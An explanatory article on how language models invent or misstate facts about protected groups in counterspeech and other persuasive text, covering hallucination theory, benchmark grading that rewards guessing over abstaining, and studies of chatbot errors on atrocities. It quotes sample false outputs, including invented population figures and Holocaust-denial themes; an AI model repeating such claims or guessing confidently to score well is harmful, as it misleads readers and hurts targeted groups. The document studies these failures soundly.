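# Unsupported factual claims in persuasive text that language models write about social groups, and how far retrieved evidence reduces them

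## What counts as an unsupported claim about a social group

People use language models to write persuasive text about social groups, such as replies to hateful posts, debate arguments, campaign material and sometimes propaganda. This text often relies on facts, such as a population figure or a crime rate, which the models sometimes make up. Researchers have studied the problem mainly for protected groups, which law or policy shields from discrimination based on a shared trait such as religion, ethnicity, sex, disability or sexual orientation. The usual remedy is retrieval grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant documents and the model writes from them.

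*Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech* (Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini, 2021) includes an early example from GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. The model had been fine-tuned (trained further) on pairs of hateful messages and expert replies. Its reply to the message "Muslims are invading our country" put the number of Muslims in the UK in 2016 at 16,938,000. Official statistics put the number just above 3 million. The reply also included the claims that the number was increasing by 2% "if you exclude London" and that this increase did not seem very significant.

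A careful reader can spot some of the problems without looking anything up. Leaving out London cannot turn a head count into a growth rate, the reply names no source, and 17 million is a strange figure to give someone who believes in an invasion, because it supports that belief. But the figure itself does not look wrong. It comes with a year and is rounded like an official estimate, and Chung and colleagues call the reply "fluent and credible". A reader can tell that the figure is wrong only by already knowing the correct one or looking it up.

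Few people know what share of Britain's population is Muslim. The Office for National Statistics estimated that 3,372,966 of the 65,288,422 people in Great Britain were Muslim in the year to March 2018, about 5%. The invented figure would be about 26%. When pollsters asked 1,015 British adults in 2013, the average guess was 24%, according to Ipsos' *Perceptions are not reality*. In a later poll, from the same year as the invented statistic, the figure was one in six, still more than three times the real share, according to HuffPost UK's *Public Over-Estimates Number Of Muslims In Britain, Poll Finds* (2016). *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Americans make the same mistake about Muslims, Jews and other minorities, and YouGov found it again for small groups in a 2025 survey of 3,906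 people. GPT-2's number therefore nearly matched a common misconception, and a reader who tested it against a general impression of the country could easily have accepted it.

### False, or only unsupported

GPT-2's figure of 16,938,000 is a hallucination, a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by anything available to the model. It is also a factuality error, a statement that contradicts the facts. An unsupported claim is a checkable statement that the evidence at hand does not support, whether or not it is true.

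In *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021) include a GPT-2 reply with the statistic that lesbian, gay and bisexual youth are almost five times as likely as heterosexual youth to have attempted suicide. The statistic may well be right, but it appears without a source, so the claim is unsupported until somebody finds the survey behind it.

A faithfulness error is a statement that departs from, misuses or ignores the material the model was given. *F2RL* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training models to write evidence-based replies, illustrates both kinds of error with a made-up thread. A user posts that all Jews are cheap, greedy and materialistic. One person answers that Jews donate 100 billion dollars a year. Another describes how Jewish communities formed in colonial America, with one of the largest in Charleston, South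 Carolina, until about 1830. A third writes that Jews are often considered philanthropists, cites the Jewish Federations of North America, an umbrella organisation that raises and distributes more than 3 billion dollars a year, and links to its website.

Wang and colleagues label the 100 billion figure a factuality error. They label the settlement history a faithfulness error because it does not answer the accusation, though it may all be true. They argue that faithfulness in this kind of writing mostly fails when the reply does not rebut the hateful message or does not properly use the evidence supplied.

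They present the reply with the 3 billion figure as the good one, and it is clearly better than the others. But the 3 billion is what one organisation raises, so it supports a claim about that organisation and is weak evidence of how generous Jews are in general. It also does not refute the 100 billion figure, because the two measure different things. On the evidence in the thread, the 100 billion is unsupported, and showing that it is false would take another source, on total giving. Most checks of model output have the same limit. They show whether some documents support a sentence, but not whether the sentence is true, unless the documents happen to settle that.

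Papers use these words loosely. Wang and colleagues use "factuality" for a score that estimates support, meaning whether the retrieved evidence entails the reply (the reply must be true if the evidence is). *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025) compares replies written with and without retrieval. Its human raters score "factuality" from 1 to 3, using a definition that begins with how informative the reply is. High scores on these two measures may therefore have little to do with each other.

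Whether a source supports a claim also depends on the claim's exact wording. The ONS gave its figure of 3,372,966 Muslims in answer to a question about the UK, but the figure covers only Great Britain, leaves out people in communal establishments such as care homes, and is based on a survey. A reply stating that 3,372,966 Muslims live in the UK would be close to the truth but would still go beyond its source. It would also become outdated. The 2021 census counted 3.9 million Muslims in England and Wales alone, or 6.5% of the population there, according to ONS's *Religion, England and Wales* (2022). A model that states the older number in the present tense therefore gets the current population wrong, even though it copied the number accurately from its document.

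### Which sentences need a source

Much good counterspeech (a non-hostile reply that contests hate speech, which some papers call a counter narrative) contains no factual claims to check. In *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 papers and wrote a sample reply for each common strategy, all answering the charge that immigrants are "invading and stealing our resources". Their example of denouncing asks the speaker to stop using racist slurs and calls such talk unacceptable, which is a value judgement that no document could support or refute.

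Their example of arguing from facts is the claim that migrants on the whole contribute more to public finances than they take out. This claim needs a source, and the example refers to one. But the examples of most other strategies also contain checkable claims. The warning of consequences includes the claims that spreading hateful content is illegal and that police will knock on the door. Whether the law is as described depends on the country and the content. The example of a positive tone includes the claim that Britain's health service could not function without immigrant workers. Even the counter-question, whether Britain has enough qualified workers of its own to fill all its jobs, makes its point only if the answer is no.

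The oddest case is the appeal to fellow feeling that begins "As a British national, I know life is hard here right now". The sympathy needs no citation, but the nationality is a factual claim about the speaker, and it is false when a model posts the sentence under its own name.

It makes sense to judge each statement separately by asking whether a document could show it to be wrong. Some statements will still be hard to classify. "Islam is a religion of tolerance" is phrased as a fact, but it is hard to imagine a document that would settle it, and most people who write it are expressing a judgement about what is central to the faith. Bonaldi, Martone and Guerini (2026), in *CATCH-ME if you RAG*, applied a similar rule when they built a set of 2,015 dialogues in which an invented counterspeaker answers hate mixed with misinformation. Their experts linked each reply to the passage it drew on,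 which had to contain all the relevant information, but linked no passage to turns such as "Where did you get this information?"

### Why most of the evidence comes from counterspeech

Persuasive text in which models make claims about groups includes counterspeech, debate arguments, advocacy and hostile propaganda. Debate arguments differ from counterspeech in more than setting. Fanton and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 128,178 argument pairs from the debating site Kialo. With no further training on counterspeech, the model answered a call to kill all Jews by suggesting alternatives, such as converting them to another religion. The reply objects to the killing, but it is unsuitable to post as counterspeech. Advocacy, such as a campaign page or a funding appeal, makes a group's case without needing an attack to respond to. Hostile propaganda makes the case against the group, and an invented fact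 in it is usually an accusation.

Counterspeech dominates the research for practical reasons. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) already trained people to answer hate online, so researchers had experts and a standard for judging models. Three such organisations ask writers in their guidelines to "use credible evidence" and reliable sources. Hostile text is harder to collect. When Bonaldi and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write the hateful side of a conversation one turn at a time, it frequently refused, although it would write a whole dialogue at once. They fine-tuned another model to write the hateful turns instead. Findings from counterspeech may not fully apply to the other kinds of text, because a typical English reply in the older data is about 21 words long and has room for one statistic at most, while a page of advocacy or propaganda can contain dozens.

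Much of the work rests on two datasets. For *CONAN*, Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues (2019) had more than 100 NGO staff write 4,078 pairs of anti-Muslim messages and replies in English, French and Italian. Annotators then expanded the set to about 15,000 pairs by paraphrase and translation. Fanton and colleagues' Multi-Target CONAN has 5,000 English pairs, most of them drafted by GPT-2 and corrected by trained reviewers. The messages target Muslims, Jews, migrants, women, disabled people, people of colour and LGBT+ people, among others.

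Annotators sorted the CONAN replies by type, and "facts" made up 37% to 47% of the labels, depending on the language. Most of the rest were denouncing, questions, accusations of hypocrisy and humour, so a large part of what experts write needs no source. The factual replies do need sources but came without them. The experts worked from their own knowledge, under instructions to follow their intuitions "without over-thinking", and Chung and colleagues noted in 2021 that they knew of no good dataset that paired replies with the knowledge behind them. A model fine-tuned on such pairs is therefore trained on many statistics without their sources. Newer datasets include supporting material. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) lists a descendant of CONAN that attaches background knowledge to 2,384 pairs in four languages, and every dialogue in CATCH-ME draws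 on at least one fact-checking article.

### The steps of a grounded system

A grounded system first turns the hateful message into a search query, which for the invasion post might be "Muslim population UK". A retriever uses the query to fetch candidate passages from a collection of documents, the knowledge base. A slower component, the reranker, often reorders them by relevance, and the system keeps the best few. The model receives these passages with the message and writes the reply. Finally, a program or a person compares the reply with the passages. Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini, who built the first complete system of this kind for counterspeech, recommended this comparison but did not implement it, and wanted an NGO worker to decide which replies to send.

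### Who a false claim harms

A false claim that attacks a social group has obvious victims. Chung and colleagues write in their review that abuse can leave its targets afraid and unsure of their physical safety, and that it can deepen prejudice among people who only read it.

A false claim made in defence of a group can hurt that group. The figure of 16,938,000 supports the claim of an invasion that it was meant to rebut. An invented 100 billion dollars in donations reinforces the belief, among people who already hold it, that Jews control vast wealth. In Multi-Target CONAN, GPT-2 drafted a reply about transgender people in which hate crimes were "down to 28 percent, since 2014". A reviewer changed this to say that they had almost doubled. Without the correction, a reply meant to protect transgender people would have led readers to think that the danger to them was shrinking when it was growing.

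One search shows that the Muslim population figure is false, and the author of the hateful post has every reason to run it. After that, the true parts of the reply are easier to dismiss, and so is the next reply from the same organisation. Bystanders, who are the intended audience more often than the author is, come away either misinformed or distrustful. A discredited correction is also unlikely to help the post's targets. Chung and colleagues cite an experiment in which factual corrections gave victims support and kept them from hating back.

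The size of these harms is unknown. The same review calls false statements "particularly intolerable" in counterspeech because they can elicit hatred, and Wang and colleagues warn that factual errors can undermine a reply's effect. Both points are plausible, but neither paper supports them with an experiment measuring how a false defence of a group affects readers.

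## Why language models state facts they do not have

A language model assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, developers adjust it to give higher probabilities to the words that come next in a vast collection of documents. Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of a whole sentence, so a model that predicts next words well also reflects which sentences people write more often. Pretraining gives false sentences in the collection the same weight as true ones.

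Language models learn fluent wording much more easily than individual facts. Sentences about the size of a religious group in a country follow a few patterns, which the model can learn from documents about every group and country. The number of Muslims in the UK in 2016 appears only in documents about that population. If the model has not learned that number, it spreads probability over many numbers of about the right length, and the program that generates the text still picks one. The resulting sentence has the right grammar, year and commas but a wrong number, such as 16,938,000.

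*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday to show how predicting words differs from stating facts. "Sandwich" and "salad" are both good predictions after "tuna", so a phone keyboard should suggest both. But a model that writes such a sentence from scratch, with a name, a restaurant and a day, will almost always write something false. Early models that looked only at the previous two words rarely caused this problem, because most of their output was gibberish that nobody would believe.

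Telling a language model to answer only if it knows does not reliably stop it from guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave DeepSeek-V3 this instruction and asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Facts with no pattern

Kalai and Vempala proved that good prediction itself leads to some of these errors in calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the claims it generates with a probability of one in a million each make up, on average, one in a million of the claims in real text.

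Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. It excludes sums, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic. They assume ideal training data, with no falsehoods and at most one fact per document.

Suppose that a model learns from ten sentences, each giving the Muslim share of the population of an invented town to the nearest tenth of a percent. Four sentences are about Aldmere, three are about Brackwell, and Corley, Denholt and Estwick have one each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next sentence will be about a new town is the share of sentences about towns that appear only once, which is 3 in 10 here. If many towns have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared yet.

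If the estimate is right, a calibrated model has to write about unseen towns 30% of the time, because real text does. Each of those towns has 1,001 possible figures, from 0.0% to 100.0%, and only one is right, so almost all of that 30% will be false. The model may recall Corley's figure correctly but still go wrong on the towns it never saw, and the number of towns seen once can be used to estimate how many of those there are.

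In the general result, the hallucination rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than the share of facts that appear only once in training, minus the model's miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. One of these terms depends on the ratio of true facts to possible falsehoods, and the other shrinks as the training set grows. The result assumes a regularity condition, which is that no unseen fact is far more likely than the rest.

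Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about somebody's lunch appear only once in the training data, in which case a calibrated model would make up about half of its statements about lunches. References to academic articles, however, appear on CVs, on university pages and in several indexes, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent them. Models became notorious for inventing them anyway, so something else must also cause hallucination, such as a model being too small to store everything in its training data.

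The theorem does not explain GPT-2's wrong figure for British Muslims, because many documents give the true number. The limited capacity of a 2019 model is a more likely cause. The theorem applies better to obscure statistics, such as one group's share of one town's population in one year.

### From checking statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to all kinds of errors, and to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". They argue that a model that writes only valid statements could also be used to check statements, so if checking is hard, writing without errors must be hard too.

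Every plausible statement belongs either to a set V of valid statements or to a set E of errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each. The probability of statement x is p(x) in the source of the training text, and the probability that the model generates it is q(x). The model's error rate, q(E), is the total probability that it generates a statement in E.

The checking test, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, is half valid statements, drawn according to p, and half errors, picked at random from E. The model takes the test by accepting a statement if q(x) is above 1/|E| and rejecting it otherwise. Its misclassification rate is the share of the test that it gets wrong. The theorem is then:

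error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ, measures miscalibration. It equals |q(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of statements that the model accepts, q(A) is how often the model generates statements in A, and p(A) is how often those statements occur in real text.

The model can fail the test by accepting errors or by rejecting valid statements. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors that the model accepts is at most the probability with which it generates accepted errors. The share of valid statements that it rejects is within δ of the probability with which it generates rejected statements, which include both errors and valid statements. Each rejected valid statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they contribute at most |V|/|E|. The probabilities of generating accepted and rejected errors add up to the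 error rate, so the two shares add up to at most the error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ. Each half of the test carries half the weight, so this sum is twice the misclassification rate, and rearranging gives the theorem.

For a model that answers prompts, the threshold becomes 1/m, where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, divided by m.

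To apply the bound to the invented towns, suppose that the model has learned the figures for the towns it saw, that 30% of questions are about other towns, and that it always answers with a figure. For an unseen town, it can only spread its probability evenly over the 1,001 possible figures, so each gets 1/1,001. This is just below the threshold of 1/1,000, so the model rejects every figure, including the true one. It therefore rejects 30% of the valid half of the test, or 15% of the whole test. Doubling this gives 30%. The term δ is zero, and the correction is 2/1,000 because each question has two valid answers (the true figure and "I don't know") and 1,000 wrong ones. The error rate must be at least 29.8%, and the actual rate is just under 30%.

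For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues give a second bound that needs no checking test. It uses the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that appear exactly once in training with a real answer, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and if questions have different numbers of wrong answers, the formula uses the smallest. With ten sentences, the third term is above 15, so the formula guarantees no minimum error rate. Suppose instead that there are 100 million sentences about many towns, groups and years, and 30 million of them are the only sentence on their question. The singleton rate is still 0.3, but the third term falls to about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model would then give false figures at least 28.3% of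 the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate, with these numbers, would be at most 30.1%, so the bound is close to the best possible.

All of this matters mainly if real models are well calibrated after pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues argue that they should be reasonably so. If a model gave its accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such simple improvements. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later training made it less so.

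### Whether a model can avoid these errors

Kalai and colleagues argue against the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system that looks up answers in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. A model that always says "I don't know" never makes an error either, because that counts as a valid answer, but it is less useful.

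Such systems satisfy the theorem with a large δ because they abstain (decline to state a fact) far more often than the writers of the training text did. A calibrated model abstains only as often as those writers, which is rarely, since people who do not know how many Muslims live in a town seldom publish a page saying so. Pretraining therefore provides few examples of abstention.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, defend the claim that errors are inevitable. One of their proofs lists all models and all possible inputs, then defines the truth so that it differs from the first model's answer on the first input, from the second model's answer on the second input, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input. Because the truth is constructed to produce these errors, the proof does not show how often models would be wrong on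 ordinary questions. It also counts any output other than the defined truth as an error, including "I don't know". Those who defend the claim of inevitability and those who reject it therefore disagree partly about what counts as an error.

Mohsin and colleagues argue that a model of finite size cannot hold an unlimited number of unrelated facts, and they expect it to lose specific dates, numbers and details about rarely mentioned subjects. The model could also lose facts that appear several times in training, which the singleton argument does not cover. But their argument does not show that a model could not learn to abstain when it has lost a fact.

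The bounds also treat group statistics as random, but a model that has learned a group's share of the population nationally and in a neighbouring town can make a decent guess at its share in a given town. The guess will rarely be right to the nearest tenth of a percent, and the theorem counts every wrong answer equally. If the true figure is 5.2%, both 5.1% and 52% are errors, although in a reply to a hateful post 5.1% would probably do no harm and 52% would do serious harm.

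Real training data also contain falsehoods, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual error rates to be higher than their bounds. Some falsehoods are common enough for a model to learn them well. GPT-2's figure may have come from repeated misinformation or from a random guess, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

Longer responses are more likely to contain a false claim. The theorem counts a response as one error however many falsehoods it contains. If each statistic had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a reply with one statistic would contain an error 5% of the time, and a campaign page with ten would contain at least one about 40% of the time.

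Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a source document it has been given, because a checker can compare the text with the source and reject mismatches. They also see a case for looking facts up in a database while writing, even one built entirely from the training data. This is a theoretical argument for retrieval grounding, but it assumes that the source contains the answer and that the checker works.

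### How grading rewards guessing

Pretraining explains why a model starts out making things up. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, could then teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human or AI feedback reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But they also cite an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on facts new to it first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point to a further risk, that human raters prefer answers that agree with them.

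Kalai and colleagues mostly blame the way models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a blind guess about an unseen town, with a 1 in 1,001 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining. Developers who choose the version of a model with the best scores will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

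If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the same guess scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8 points on average, so the model does better by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 points (the paper prints 2, which does not fit its own formula), and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. Some school exams, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties for years.

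"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth used a 10-point scale on which "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. The paper therefore argues that adding more hallucination tests will not be enough while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses. Search does not remove the incentive either, because these benchmarks still reward guessing whenever a search finds nothing useful.

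OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article with the same title as the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Grading that counts only correct answers puts the older model slightly ahead, even though it made almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, the older model would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer −4. Even the newer model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, because more than half of its answers were wrong.

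The comparison shows that ordinary grading can favour the worse guesser, but the two models differ in other ways, so we can't tell from it how much of the guessing comes from the grading. Training the same model under both scoring rules would give better evidence.

### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which scores parametric knowledge, meaning what a model can state from training alone. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the benchmark's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions the model did not attempt. The rate therefore shows how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the correct answer, not what share of all its answers are false.

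This formula would give o4-mini a rate of 99% (75 out of 76) on SimpleQA and gpt-5-thinking-mini 33% (26 out of 78). OpenAI divides by all questions instead, so it reports 75% and 26%. The error rate in the theorems is also a share of everything the model writes.

On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest share of correct answers of any model, so answering many questions correctly and declining to answer when it lacks the facts are separate abilities.

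For three of these models, the published scores are enough to estimate the outcomes of all the questions. Artificial Analysis' net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and for Claude Opus 5.5 it is 48.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
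| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The last column comes closest to what a reader of persuasive text sees, since the text contains only the claims the model made. By that measure, about one in five of Claude Opus 5.5's answers was wrong. It also answered far more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon, which gave no full answer to half of them.

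When Artificial Analysis updated the benchmark in October, it removed the questions that models had largely mastered. The remaining questions are hard, and a question about a national census statistic would usually be easier. They cover business, law, health, science, software, and the humanities and social sciences, but the published rates do not separate out claims about protected groups. The rates measure a general tendency to guess, so the rate for invented statistics about Muslims or migrants could be higher or lower.

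How often models hallucinate can change quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, it found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to the news site The Decoder, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a rate of 81%. By 2026, the rate among Google's models had fallen to 4%. The comparison is rough because the questions have changed, but that change is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

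Leaderboards have started to change too. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 10% of its overall ranking on correct answers on AA-Omniscience and 5% on avoiding hallucination, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's strong result under the previous version of the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. This is a small step towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Yet OpenAI and Google compete on the same leaderboards, and OpenAI's newest model has a hallucination rate of 59%, while Google's has a rate of 11%. Public grading may encourage guessing, but developers evidently have a lot of freedom over how much their models guess.

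## Which claims about protected groups go wrong

The size of a protected group depends on the year, the territory and who counts as a member. For example, the official figures of 3.37 million Muslims in Great Britain in 2018 and 3.9 million in England and Wales in 2021 are both sound.

A model that has learned both figures can easily mix them up. If it presents them both as figures for the UK, the Muslim population appears to have grown by 16% in three years. The figures cover different populations, so the gap between them is not a growth rate, though there may have been some growth. If the model instead applies the census share of 6.5% to the whole of Great Britain, it gets about 4.2 million, which neither source supports. Crime rates are even easier to confuse, since "migrants" can mean people born abroad or people without citizenship, and the rate can count arrests or convictions.

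Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025) documented a mix-up of this kind in *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*. They asked five language models about four mass atrocities, including the Holodomor, the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine. One question was whether more than 10 million people died on the territory of present-day Ukraine. The right answer was no, since estimates run from 3.9 to 7 million. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro added victims from regions outside that territory where many Ukrainians lived, such as Kuban, and argued that the total could then exceed 10 million.

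Even a rounded number can lead a chatbot to repeat a theme of Holocaust denial. The museum at Majdanek, a Nazi camp in occupied Poland, puts the number of dead at 80,000, about 60,000 of them Jews. When Ulloa and colleagues asked in German whether 80,000 was an exaggeration, Gemini answered yes, because the exact figure was 78,000. That figure is defensible, since it matches an estimate published in 2005, but the reader still sees a chatbot agreeing that the death toll is exaggerated.

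Small groups and lesser-known events also appear in fewer documents, while people repeat stereotypes constantly. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a set of 112 negatively worded questions that the accompanying text did not settle. Meta's LLaMA-3 gave the stereotyped answer to all of them, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave it to none. On questions without the negative wording, LLaMA-3 again gave 112 stereotyped answers, compared with five for Claude Sonnet 4 and three for Gemini 2.0 Flash. All of these models presumably learned from text full of stereotypes, so later training probably accounts for much of the difference.

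### Kinds of error

GPT-2 invented the figure of 16,938,000 British Muslims. A real number with a false source is harder to catch. Some Holocaust deniers claim that the Red Cross reported only 300,000 deaths in the German concentration camps. According to the Simon Wiesenthal Center, which Ulloa and colleagues quote, the Red Cross never compiled such a figure, and the number came from the Swiss newspaper *Die Tat*, which in 1955 estimated that this many Germans had died in the camps. Meta's Llama 3.1 described the figure as an underestimate but still attributed it to the Red Cross.

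Models also invent events and quotations. *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a report for UNESCO, describes how ChatGPT invented a "Holocaust by drowning", in which the Nazis and their collaborators murdered Jews en masse in rivers and lakes. No such campaign took place. The model apparently adapted the term "Holocaust by bullets", which refers to real mass shootings. Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, made up quotations from witnesses to massacres. Models can also confirm stories that other people made up. When fact-checkers at Full Fact asked several chatbots about false stories, one Gemini model wrongly confirmed that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons.

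Sometimes a model attaches a fact to the wrong group. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, killed members of the country's Vietnamese minority, and a tribunal later recognised this as genocide. But when Ulloa and colleagues asked in Khmer whether the Vietnamese had perpetrated the Cambodian genocide, Llama's answer was yes. Models can also attach details to the wrong event. Bard's account of the 1941 massacre in Liubar, Ukraine, included details from the much better-known massacre at Babyn Yar, so it was wrong about how the victims died and whether Ukrainian collaborators took part.

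Persuasive writing often uses one person to represent a whole group. A reply might answer "Muslims hate this country" with the story of a decorated Muslim soldier. Examples that contradict a stereotype can work, and Chung and colleagues cite a review of efforts to prevent violent radicalisation in which they were among the techniques with the most noticeable results. But the reply goes wrong if it generalises from the soldier, because one person is poor evidence about millions. The tests described below did not check for generalisations from a single person. The closest documented case is Llama's agreement, in Khmer, that the Khmer Rouge had killed everyone who wore glasses, a popular oversimplification that generalises from what happened to some victims.

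A model can also counter a hostile stereotype with a flattering one. Russian propaganda uses the history of wartime collaboration to demonise Ukrainians. When researchers asked Bard about that history in Ukrainian, it claimed that Ukrainians had taken part in killing Jews only once, in the Lviv pogrom of 1941, and that the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera, who collaborated with the Nazis for a time, had personally rejected their ideas. *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) lists both claims as misleading. Defending Ukrainians against the propaganda does not require such claims, because the guilt of collaborators does not extend to a whole nation.

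### Tests on the history of persecuted groups

The UNESCO report attributed some of these errors to data voids, topics on which a system has too little information, and warned that accuracy depended on the language of the question. Its main evidence on chatbots came from 2023. In September of that year, Makhortykh and colleagues asked Bard, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat 74 questions about wartime atrocities in Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They compared the 666 answers with a baseline drawn from work by Western and Ukrainian experts. Their analysis came out in 2026 but describes chatbots that have since changed completely.

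Even the best combinations of chatbot and language matched the baseline only about half the time. Bard and ChatGPT reached about 70% in English on general questions about the Holocaust. Answers about lesser-known massacres were worse, and those about atrocities against Ukrainians tended to be the worst. ChatGPT gave no fully correct answers to these questions in Ukrainian. More than half of Bard's answers also contained false claims about things the questions hadn't asked. The researchers asked each question only once per chatbot and language, so chance may explain some of the differences.

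Ulloa and colleagues tested newer models in November 2024 and found that 37 of 370 answers (10%) were wrong. Their test was also easier, because it used yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. They examined the models' explanations only when the answer was wrong, so they would have missed an invented detail in the explanation of a correct "no".

| Atrocity | Wrong answers | All answers | Error rate |
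|---|---|---|---|
| Holodomor | 2 | 90 | 2% |
| Holocaust | 5 | 90 | 6% |
| Genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda | 10 | 90 | 11% |
| Cambodian genocide, in English | 2 | 45 | 4% |
| Cambodian genocide, in Khmer | 18 | 55 | 33% |

In English, the models did about as well on Cambodia as on the Holocaust, so the high error rate for Cambodia comes mostly from the use of Khmer. Khmer makes up about 0.12% of web content, compared with 20% for English. One of the five models, Mistral's Mixtral, could barely use Khmer and answered one question with "Angkor Wat". But a small share of web content does not always lead to poor answers, since the models did about as well in Ukrainian (0.44%) as in English.

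With nine questions per atrocity, a single question can also change the result. Eight of the ten errors on Rwanda came from one question, which asked whether the international tribunal had convicted Théoneste Bagosora of conspiracy to commit genocide. Many consider him the mastermind of the genocide, but the tribunal convicted him of genocide and not of conspiracy. Some of the five Holocaust errors are debatable. In German, two models objected to the word "genocide" or to the dates in the question, and German speakers use "genocide" less often for the Holocaust.

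Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, tested longer texts. They collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions and wrote two short accounts of each, one factual and one reflecting a known distortion. Five mid-sized models then wrote about every event in 11 formats, including a textbook passage, a debate argument and a social media post. Three other models judged whether each text was closer to the factual account. By majority vote, the share of texts that were not closer to it ranged from 10.6% for xAI's Grok 3 mini to 31.6% for Mistral 7B. When the prompts explicitly asked for the distorted version, the share rose to between 81% and 97%.

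Under neutral prompts, the models rarely presented the distortion as true (0.8% to 4.2% of the judges' ratings of the texts that failed). More often, they left out or toned down the worst facts, or treated both accounts as equally valid. For GPT-4.1 mini, omission and softening made up 54.5% of these ratings. Ortu and colleagues give the example of calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". Checking individual sentences could easily miss this, because each sentence may be accurate.

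Ortu and colleagues also published failure rates by country, such as 11.4% for Germany, 12.2% for Russia and 22.7% for the United Kingdom. We can't treat these as error rates for claims about protected groups, because the events include censorship and a nuclear accident as well as persecution. The 79 events are also spread across 38 countries and regions, and most countries have very few. Iran's rate, the highest, is based on one event. No historian helped write the accounts, and human raters checked only 30 of the texts.

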